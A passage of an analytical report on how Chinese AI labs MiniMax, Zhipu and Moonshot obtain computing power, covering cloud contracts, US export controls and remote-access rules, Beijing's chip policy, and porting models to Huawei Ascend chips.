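To reach the 2026 cap, MiniMax would have to spend an average of $37 million a month with Alibaba in the second half of the year, up from $12.6 million in the first half. At MiniMax's 2025 rate of $2 per chip-hour, that would be an increase from about 8,600 chips running continuously to about 26,000. The actual chip counts will differ, because the bill also covers storage, networks and security, and newer chips cost more. But an increase of this size would make MiniMax's Alibaba contract comparable in scale to the 20,000-chip cluster that Moonshot reportedly uses.

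### Outside quotes and the shareholder vote

MiniMax pays Alibaba's standard rates, which Alibaba sets "from time to time". Before each new purchase, MiniMax compares Alibaba's price with those of at least two unconnected suppliers, and it repeats the comparison for its main services every six months. It also considers the quality, timing and certainty of delivery, so it may choose Alibaba even when another supplier is cheaper.

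Gram Capital checked Alibaba's prices by picking one of MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba at random from each of the first three quarters of 2026 and comparing it with two similar purchases from unconnected suppliers. In these nine records, Alibaba's prices were no worse for MiniMax than the others. The sample is small, and MiniMax supplied the records. Gram Capital also said that it had not investigated either company's business in depth. Still, the records show that MiniMax was buying comparable services elsewhere throughout the period, which matters more for its independence than the price.

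MiniMax shareholders voted on the new caps on 15 September 2026. The circular, sent three weeks earlier, gives the proposed figures. MiniMax's *Notice of Extraordinary General Meeting* (2026) lists the caps as an ordinary resolution, which passes with more than half of the votes cast. Alibaba could not vote on it, and its representative on MiniMax's board had abstained when the directors considered the contract.

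However, "independent" here means independent of Alibaba, so MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, could vote. His special shares gave him about 69% of all votes, enough to pass the resolution alone. He had also signed the board's letter recommending approval. If the resolution had failed, MiniMax could have spent only another $39.4 million with Alibaba in 2026, about half of what it paid in the first half of the year.

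### How much of MiniMax's computing comes from Alibaba

The 30% figure is easy to misread because MiniMax divides everything it buys from Alibaba by its research spending. Some of those purchases are for serving users, which companies normally count as a cost of sales, and research spending includes salaries as well as computing.

MiniMax's accounts allow a rough estimate of Alibaba's share of its computing bill. In the first half of 2026, research spending and cost of sales came to $392.6 million. Alibaba's $75.6 million was 19% of that, but its share of the computing bill should be higher, because the total also includes staff and other expenses. For a high estimate, suppose that computing is 70% of research spending, as it is at Zhipu, and that serving costs nothing. Alibaba's share would then be about 36%. The true figure is probably between the two. Losing a fifth or a third of its computing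 would hurt MiniMax badly in the middle of a training run, but it would still have most of its machines if the other suppliers stayed.

MiniMax does not name those other suppliers. ChinaTalk found that of the eight cloud suppliers in MiniMax's listing documents, five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore and one is incorporated in both countries. The Singapore companies could still have Chinese parents. The list covers MiniMax's whole history, so it may use fewer than eight suppliers at any one time. The foreign suppliers probably help MiniMax serve customers abroad, who brought in 60.8% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

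MiniMax also buys on credit from its suppliers. At the end of June it owed them $170.1 million, up from $57.7 million six months earlier. These bills are normally due within 30 to 90 days and carry no interest. The accounts don't name the creditors, but many are presumably cloud providers, since MiniMax spends most of its money on cloud services. A cloud provider could put pressure on a lab by demanding payment sooner, but this would have little effect on MiniMax at present, because it had about $1.3 billion in cash and similar assets in June and raised another $2 billion in July.

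MiniMax may be starting to own more of the computing equipment it uses. Its property and equipment rose from $1.6 million to $74.9 million in the first half of 2026, and its long-term prepayments and similar assets rose from under $1 million to $100.8 million. MiniMax does not explain either increase. The equipment could be servers, and the prepayments could be deposits on machines or future cloud services. Even if all the equipment is servers, it cost slightly less than MiniMax paid Alibaba in the same six months, so the company still depends on rented computing.

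### Zhipu's computing bill

Zhipu disclosed before its listing that it spent 1,552.8 million yuan (about $220 million) on computing services for research and development in 2024, or 70.7% of its R&D spending. That share rose to 71.8% in the first half of 2025.

Zhipu's 71.8% is not comparable with MiniMax's 30%, because it covers research spending on all of Zhipu's computing suppliers, while MiniMax's figure covers payments to Alibaba alone. The figures therefore don't show that Zhipu depends on its hosts more than twice as heavily as MiniMax does. If Zhipu buys equally from many suppliers, losing any one of them could hurt it less than losing Alibaba would hurt MiniMax.

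Zhipu's research and development spending grew by 45% in 2025, to 3.18 billion yuan, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)* (2026). If computing stayed at about 71% of that, Zhipu spent nearly 2.3 billion yuan (roughly $320 million) on research computing, more than MiniMax's entire research spending that year. This estimate, which does not come from the company, is about three times Zhipu's revenue of 724 million yuan.

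Serving customers has become more expensive as well. Zhipu's cost of revenue more than tripled in 2025, and its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service) fell from 56% to 41%. At least part of the added cost probably came from running models for more users.

Investors pay for the difference. By the end of June, Zhipu had spent about HK$3.9 billion ($500 million), or 93% of its listing proceeds, in under six months. That month it was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) on Shanghai's STAR Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies, mainly to develop models, according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). A fall in Zhipu's share price can therefore have some of the same effect as a host refusing service, because without new money the company would have to cut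 back the computing that its research needs.

### Could Zhipu change suppliers?

Zhipu told investors before its listing that it could switch to other computing providers without major difficulty. Like MiniMax, it withholds the names of its main suppliers, but ChinaTalk found that the largest ones change from year to year and give Zhipu both short and long credit periods. This gives the claim some support, since a company tied to one host would probably have a more stable list. But all the cloud suppliers on the list are Chinese, so switching among them would not protect Zhipu from a problem that affected every Chinese cloud.

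Four days after releasing GLM-5 in February 2026, and soon after its listing, Zhipu publicly invited chip makers, computing providers and companies that run models for others to become its "computing power partners". The supply of clusters with Chinese chips was not growing fast enough to meet demand, according to CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026). Zhipu and MiniMax also raised their API prices in 2026 because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited, Caixin Global reported.

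This doesn't show that the claim was false. Zhipu was looking for more computing, not replacing a supplier that had left it, and a company can find it easy to move a steady amount of work between clouds but hard to find extra machines when everyone else is looking too. The second case matters more for judging what a host could do to a lab, because in a shortage the other clouds might have nothing to rent.

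MiniMax is more cautious than Zhipu about this. It warns that a cloud provider might restrict its access or end the contract, and that it could then face temporary interruptions and extra costs while it looked for another. Both companies were writing for investors, and admitting dependence on a supplier may lower the price at which a lab can sell its shares, while hiding it risks a lawsuit. Neither company estimates how long a move would take.

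### What the filings leave out

Neither company discloses how many chips it rents, what type they are or which country they are in. MiniMax also doesn't split its Alibaba bill between training and serving. If most of the $75.6 million paid for serving, Alibaba could disrupt MiniMax's products but not its next model, and other clouds could take over fairly easily once they had the weights. If most of it paid for training, Alibaba's machines held unfinished models that no one else had.

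Most of the contract's terms are also unpublished. Under the published terms, the agreement runs to the end of 2028, Alibaba's standard prices apply, and MiniMax may not exceed the caps. They don't specify whether Alibaba has promised MiniMax a fixed number of chips, or who gets priority when MiniMax and Alibaba's own Qwen team both want more. They also don't specify whether Alibaba's engineers can open MiniMax's files, or how much notice Alibaba must give before it ends the service. The notice period matters because a lab given only a week might lose a training run, while six months would probably be enough to copy its checkpoints and arrange another cluster.

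## How export controls decide which chips the labs can use

The types of chip that MiniMax and Zhipu rent depend partly on what their hosts can get. The US government restricts sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to renting such chips in other countries. The Chinese government holds back many of the Nvidia chips that the US would allow. Both governments mostly regulate the companies that buy and own chips, but this also limits what a lab can rent and from whom.

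### What the US controls, and who needs the licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export rules and grants licences. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on how powerful the chip is, which country it is going to and which company will receive it.

BIS measures a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The H200 has the same TPP but more and faster memory.

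Before November 2026, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including China. They also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A supplier could therefore sell chips to a Singaporean cloud company without a licence but needed one to sell the same chips to Alibaba's data centre in Singapore. The rules apply to Nvidia's chips, even though a Taiwanese company makes them, because the chips are products of US technology.

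Because a lab that only rents chips doesn't receive any, the chip maker, the server company or the host applies for the licence, depending on who is passing the hardware to whom. So the lab's access depends on permission that another company has to get and keep. If BIS refuses the licence, the host can keep running its existing machines but can't add newer ones. If the licence limits who may use the chips, the host may have to turn the lab away. A host with many customers may also drop one Chinese lab to protect its supply of chips for the others.

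### From October 2022 to November 2026

- October 2022: BIS began to restrict sales of AI chips to China. Suppliers needed a licence for a chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data more slowly.
- October 2023: BIS replaced the test of connection speed with *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. This ended sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of about 2,400.
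- December 2024: BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024). These make it harder for Chinese companies such as Huawei to build competing chips.
- January 2025: The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).
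- April 2025: The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales.
- July and August 2025: The government agreed to license the H20 after all. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised it 15% of the company's revenue from AI chips in China, as CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* recounts. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.
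- December 2025 and January 2026: President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS published the terms on 15 January.
- November 2026: Nvidia announced on the 17th that it had stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper chips to China. The new rule on renting chips abroad took effect two days later.

The US has both tightened and loosened its limits. In January 2026 it agreed to license the H200, which has more than six times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 it had blocked nine months earlier. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China. The changing rules make planning hard for cloud hosts, which order chips many months before they can rent them out.

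### How many H200s reached China

The January 2026 export terms in the Federal Register (2026) cover chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS reviews each application separately and requires the supplier to show that sales to China won't delay orders from US customers. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the US, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. Nvidia also had to bring the chips through the US on their way from Taiwan and pay a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

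Two of the conditions directly affect labs that rent. The buyer must screen its customers and keep out those that US rules prohibit, and the supplier must give BIS a list of the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. If Alibaba wanted H200s for Moonshot, for example, the application would have to name Moonshot. Alibaba's older H800s carry no such conditions. This difference may be one reason Alibaba was quick to deny supplying Moonshot with H200s in particular.

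The US approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2% of its total revenue. It did not publish the number of H200s, but at an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000.

Far fewer may be in use. Reuters, as reprinted in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with the quarter's sales, because at the same assumed price those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times as much. Nvidia may have sold many of them earlier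 or may not yet have counted them as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

A shipment of 10,000 H200s is half the size of the cluster Moonshot reportedly rents from Alibaba, so a cloud host that receives one has few new chips to divide between its own AI team and the labs.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China or say whether it would resume. China had already largely refused to accept the chips, according to Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

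### What the Entity List does to Zhipu

On 16 January 2025 BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to its *Entity List* because, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), their AI research helps to modernise China's military. This means suppliers need a licence to provide Zhipu with anything subject to US export rules, including items much less advanced than AI chips, and BIS will normally refuse. The requirement applies whenever Zhipu is a party to the transaction, so a supplier can't avoid it by sending the goods through a middleman.

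Zhipu said that BIS had no factual basis for the decision, that Zhipu had all the core technology it needed, and that the listing would not substantially affect its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*). Zhipu had investors and customers to reassure, but its research spending, probably mostly on computing, kept growing quickly that year, which partly supports the claim.

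The Entity List leaves Zhipu free to raise money, sell its models abroad and use products that US rules don't cover. For a long time it also let Zhipu rent computing capacity. BIS's earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that a company providing computing capacity did not need a licence, since it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A Chinese cloud that already owned Nvidia chips could rent them to Zhipu, although Nvidia could not sell Zhipu the same chips.

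Buyers of H200s sold under the 2026 terms must keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The Federal Register gives companies restricted under the part of the export rules that contains the Entity List as an example of prohibited parties. Zhipu is on that list, so a cloud host with licensed H200s would have to refuse it. The host could serve Moonshot and MiniMax, which don't seem to be listed. Zhipu therefore has the strongest reason of the three to learn to work with Chinese chips.

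### Renting Nvidia chips outside China

Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad on a large scale. Dylan Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance was a top cloud customer of Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had been building around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and that Meta had about as much capacity worldwide at the start of 2024.

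In May 2025 BIS warned hosts that training AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List. But the warning concerned certain uses, and ordinary commercial renting continued, reportedly including Moonshot's in Southeast Asia.

In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of secretly using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips to train Kimi K3. MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026) attributes the allegation to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that foreign companies that stole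 US technology could soon face sanctions.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations completely unfounded. Moonshot doesn't seem to have publicly answered the claim about Thailand. Some analysts doubted the distillation accusation because Fable had been publicly available only briefly before K3 came out, but that timing isn't evidence of where Moonshot trained the model.

It is also unclear whether renting the Thai servers would have broken US rules. Suppliers did not yet need a licence to send such chips to a Thai company. But according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that they have always needed one if a Chinese company was the real buyer, or if Chinese companies would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing. By this reading, whether the rental was legal depends on how the host bought the servers and how much of its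 capacity Moonshot used. Nvidia had reportedly told data centres to keep Chinese customers to 49% of their capacity, just under that limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule sets its threshold as a fixed amount of computing instead of a share of the data centre. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing. This is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Blackwell chips have a much higher TPP, so the threshold is at most a few hundred of them.

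A foreign data centre with 20,000 H200s could have rented 9,800 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's 49% limit. It can now rent them only about 750 without a licence. The 512 H800s that MiniMax used for M1's reinforcement learning come to about 8 million TPP, so a lab could still run a job of that size abroad without a licence. Moonshot's reported 20,000 Hopper chips, at roughly 316 million TPP, would be 26 times the threshold.

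BIS has closed some obvious ways around this:

1. Splitting the work between sites doesn't help if the sites share resources and operate as one, because BIS adds their capacity together.
2. Using a non-Chinese intermediary doesn't help either, since the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it reaches customers who train models for Chinese companies.
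3. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

The lawyers' summaries differ on whether the threshold applies to each Chinese company or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If the limit is combined, several labs renting modest clusters in the same data centre could exceed it, and the amount each could rent would depend on how much the others rented.

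The rule also covers chips already in place. If a foreign host starts using its chips for large Chinese customers, it needs a licence for the change, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Hosts that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A lab that has broken no contract could thus lose a cluster it has used for a year because its host fails to get a licence or decides that applying isn't worth the trouble, and the lab could do little about it.

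Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the US and the supplier reports the sales. BIS has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

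Soon after the US announced the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million agreement to rent a cluster of Blackwell B300 chips in Indonesia from as early as 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot had agreed to pay about half of the price upfront, when 15% is typical. It is unclear whether it had already paid this money, about $75 million, or could get it back.

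Europe is no longer an easy alternative. Before the rule, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre about renting 8,000 or more Nvidia chips to serve users, and it also asked about chips for training. Even if the 8,000 chips were only as powerful as H200s, they would be more than ten times the threshold. BIS decides licence applications case by case and could approve one for a European host, but a host has no obvious reason to wait for approval if it can rent the same chips to someone else.

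The rule may not last in its present form. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not enacted it. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. A court might find that it does not, but a foreign host that needs Nvidia's next chips is unlikely to want to challenge the rule.

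Enforcement is another weakness, since suppliers have to rely on what foreign data-centre operators tell them about their customers. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the US suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese companies, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Even so, the legal market was large enough that the investment bank Jefferies estimated the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. Licensed Hopper sales to China at their latest quarterly rate would total less than $10 billion a year. Kress expects no loss of revenue, because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Nvidia therefore has little commercial reason to fight for the labs' access.

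### Pressure from Beijing

China's government wants its technology companies to depend less on US chips and buy from Chinese makers. If it let them import as many H200s as they wanted, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would lose customers, and with them some of the money and experience they need to improve. But the labs need more computing power now. The government is letting several large internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each while holding up the rest, apparently to relieve the worst shortages without giving up this policy.

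Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove their foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. If this guidance is still in force, a lab that rents from a new state-funded centre has to adapt its software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips or another Chinese chip.

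Private clouds have more freedom. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, at a total list price of over $35 billion, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. That is less than $12,000 per card. Graphics cards usually have slower memory and connections than data-centre chips, so they are better suited to serving models than to training large ones. The Chinese government could still hold up these cards as it did the H200s.

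China's Commerce Ministry also threatened unspecified countermeasures against the remote-access rule. These might hurt US companies but would not restore Moonshot's access to its Indonesian cluster.

### Which hosts are left

A Chinese lab that needs thousands of chips for its next training run now has few options. Data centres abroad have the best chips but need a US licence to rent out that many. New state-funded data centres in China offer Chinese chips. The Nvidia chips in China are mostly older ones that companies bought before the restrictions, plus a limited number of H200s. Their known owners include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which also compete with the labs.

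The US rules therefore probably strengthen Alibaba's position with Moonshot. Foreign hosts were useful to Moonshot partly because, unlike Alibaba, they did not own its shares or have a rival model to promote. Suppliers normally couldn't get a licence to send new Nvidia chips to a Chinese company's data centre abroad, so a lab that wanted Blackwell chips needed a host outside the Chinese conglomerates. If Alibaba raised its prices or refused it more chips in 2025, Moonshot could try a host in Malaysia or Thailand. From February 2027, a foreign host may be able to offer it only a few hundred chips.

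Zhipu has even fewer options, since it can't use licensed H200s. MiniMax has more cloud suppliers, including at least two based in Singapore, but they face the same threshold when they serve a Chinese company. All three labs can reduce their dependence on scarce Nvidia chips by moving work to Chinese ones, which more hosts can supply without US approval. Huawei sells Ascend chips to many clouds, so a lab whose software runs well on them could change hosts more easily. But the lab would then depend on Huawei's production, which US controls on memory and chipmaking equipment also limit.

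## Training and serving models on Huawei Ascend chips

Many Chinese clouds can rent out Huawei's Ascend chips, but programs written for Nvidia chips must be modified to run on them, and some kinds of work are much easier to move than others. All three labs now have models served to users on Ascend chips. But Shen (2026) reported in June, in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips, though a growing number of labs were experimenting with doing so.

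### How the chips compare

Besides fast processors, a lab needs large, fast memory and fast links between chips, because chips that share a model repeatedly wait for one another's results.

The table gives the makers' own figures. Because these chips work on numbers of different lengths, speed is in TPP, the measure in the US export rules, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. The Ascend 950PR, for example, does 1,784 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), so its TPP is about 7,100.

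| Chip | Speed (TPP) | Memory | Memory speed | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.4 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | 7,100 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2.0 TB/s |

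The Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H200, but it has slightly more memory and faster links. The older 910C has a higher total processing performance (TPP) than either 950 chip because it combines two processors in one package, but it can't calculate directly in the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that many new models use.

Huawei designed the 950PR chip for reading prompts and the 950DT for writing answers and for training. Reading a prompt takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer depends more on fast memory, so the 950PR has slower memory than the 950DT.

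Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips so closely that software can treat them almost as one machine. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system draws about 560 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including networking equipment. That was nearly four times the power of Nvidia's best rack at the time, which had 72 chips, for about 1.7 times the calculating speed. Labs that rent the system pay for the extra electricity through the rental price.

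The newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD takes the same approach with thousands of 950DT chips. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has acknowledged that a single Ascend chip is still weaker than Nvidia's best, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

### What replaces CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Over almost two decades, engineers have written a huge number of CUDA *kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Most AI researchers never write a kernel and instead work in PyTorch, a free programming framework that picks suitable CUDA kernels for them.

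Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, which includes a library of kernels, a compiler that prepares models to run, and software that handles communication between chips. A lab can keep its PyTorch code and add Huawei's adapter, torch_npu, which passes each operation to CANN, or it can rewrite the model in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework. Using MindSpore ties the lab's code more closely to Huawei, and the lab would have more work to do if it later switched back to Nvidia.

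Kernels are hard to move from Nvidia chips to Ascend because the two organise work differently. An Nvidia chip runs thousands of small threads at once. An Ascend core has separate units for multiplying matrices, for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and for moving data between slow and fast memory, and a good kernel keeps all three busy. Engineers therefore often have to redesign a fast Nvidia kernel for Ascend instead of translating it line by line.

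### Porting a model, and where it goes wrong

Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, gives an unusually frank account of a port. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, moved two jobs to a machine with sixteen Ascend 910 devices. In one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the answers of twenty other models. In the other, a version of the same model answered questions about images. Both jobs used vLLM-Ascend, Huawei's edition of a popular free program for serving models. The work involved roughly these steps:

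1. Get every operation to run. Engineers replace calls to Nvidia's libraries with calls to Huawei's and write new code for whatever is missing. Yu had to make twelve changes to vLLM-Ascend. Some faults stayed hidden until the first real request, because the start-up test used different code.
2. Split the model across the chips. The usual way of splitting this model stopped at eight devices, so Yu had to add a second kind of split to use all sixteen. Huawei's code for this second split was largely untested. It merged some of the model's internal data too early, which corrupted the output without producing an error message.
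3. Check the answers against a copy of the model that is known to work, ideally layer by layer. Yu's image model eventually matched or beat the original on a standard test.
4. Make it fast. Engineers combine many small operations into a few large kernels, so that the chip spends less time moving data. Yu had to do the opposite and switch off several speed features to get correct results.
5. Keep it running. Under heavy load the chips produced errors that stopped the service, and Yu couldn't trace them to a cause. A separate program had to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it when it failed.

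The finished service worked best with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran about five times slower. Yu tested only one machine, one version of the software and two deliberately difficult models, and Huawei has probably fixed some of the faults since. Both jobs eventually worked, but Yu's main conclusion is that the largest cost of such a move is engineers' time rather than hardware.

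Smaller, simpler models cause far fewer problems on Ascend chips. For *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B chips. They had to switch off one PyTorch feature, avoid splitting the model between chips and change how one part of the program received its inputs. After training, the model scored about the same on a mathematics test and, as intended, gave shorter answers. But it was one of Huawei's own Pangu models, so it presumably suited the chips from the start.

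Zhipu adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Ascend, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Cambricon, according to *GLM-5* (2026). The model has about 750 billion parameters, which would take up 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each. A single Ascend server has only about 1 terabyte of fast memory, so Zhipu stored most of the weights in 4 bits and the rest in 8. It also combined thirteen small operations into one kernel. By Zhipu's account, a single Chinese server then performed about as well as two Nvidia chips and cut the cost of handling long texts by half. It isn't clear how Zhipu chose the comparison, and needing a whole server to match two Nvidia chips reflects poorly on the Chinese hardware.

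### Why serving moves more easily than training

A lab that moves a finished model to Ascend chips can check the model's outputs against those it produces on Nvidia chips, but a new training run has no such reference. If a faulty kernel makes a small error at every step, the lab may only notice weeks later, when the model turns out worse than expected, and then it has to work out whether the chips or its own ideas caused the problem.

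Faults also do more damage in training, because all the chips have to stay in step. If a lab uses 1,000 servers and each fails on average once every 100 days, about ten fail every day. When the servers are running a model for users, each failure removes a thousandth of the capacity, and other servers take over the requests. A training run across all 1,000 servers may have to stop ten times a day, go back to its last checkpoint and repeat the lost work.

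Training also needs more memory than serving, because for every weight the chips must store how much it should change and at least one running average of earlier changes. It needs kernels that serving doesn't, to work backwards through the model and calculate how each weight contributed to an error.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a CloudMatrix384. With freely available training software, the chips reached 11.67% of their theoretical speed on useful calculation. The team raised this to 34.22% by changing how it split the model, overlapping tasks and rewriting kernels, partly with the help of an AI agent. These changes made training almost three times as fast.

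In the team's breakdown of a training step, traffic between chips took 52.2% of the time. DeepSeek's analysis in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests that the links between chips are fast enough for at least part of this traffic. DeepSeek's models consist partly of *experts*, sub-networks that sit on different chips, and each token goes to only a few of them. If a token is a list of *h* numbers and an expert is *d* numbers wide, the expert needs 6*hd* operations to process the token, and sending the token there and back takes 3*h* bytes. That is 2*d* operations per byte, or 6,144 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If a chip has at least one byte per second of link speed for every 6,144 operations per second, it can send this traffic during the calculation without delaying it.

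A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs links of about 163 gigabytes per second. The Ascend 950DT's links are about twelve times as fast, and the older 910C's links are several times as fast as that chip needs. This agrees with the Shenzhen measurements, in which traffic to and from experts took only 7.6% of the step. The rest came from other ways of splitting the model. One divides single calculations between chips, which then add up their partial results. Another gives different layers to different chips, so some chips wait while others finish.

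The other slow operation was sparse attention, a technique that lets a model consult only the most relevant parts of a long text. It took about a quarter of the calculation time, more than all the ordinary matrix multiplication, because the chips spent most of that time fetching scattered pieces of data. DeepSeek developed its models on Nvidia chips, which handle such irregular work more easily. A lab that planned to train on Ascend from the start could design a model that suited the chips better.

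Reinforcement learning falls between training and serving, since generating the model's attempts at a task is the same work as serving. A lab can move that part to Ascend and still update the weights on Nvidia chips.

### What Zhipu has trained on Chinese chips

Zhipu, which US rules bar from licensed H200s, has gone furthest of the three labs. In January 2026 it announced that it had fully trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore. Zhipu called it the first leading Chinese model of its kind to be fully trained on Chinese hardware, according to Invezz's *China's Zhipu trains AI image model on Huawei Ascend chips amid sanctions*. It did not disclose how many chips it used. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, and its larger half started from the weights of an older Zhipu text model. The model is good evidence that Zhipu can run a complete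 training program on Ascend, though not at the scale of GLM-5, which is more than forty times larger.

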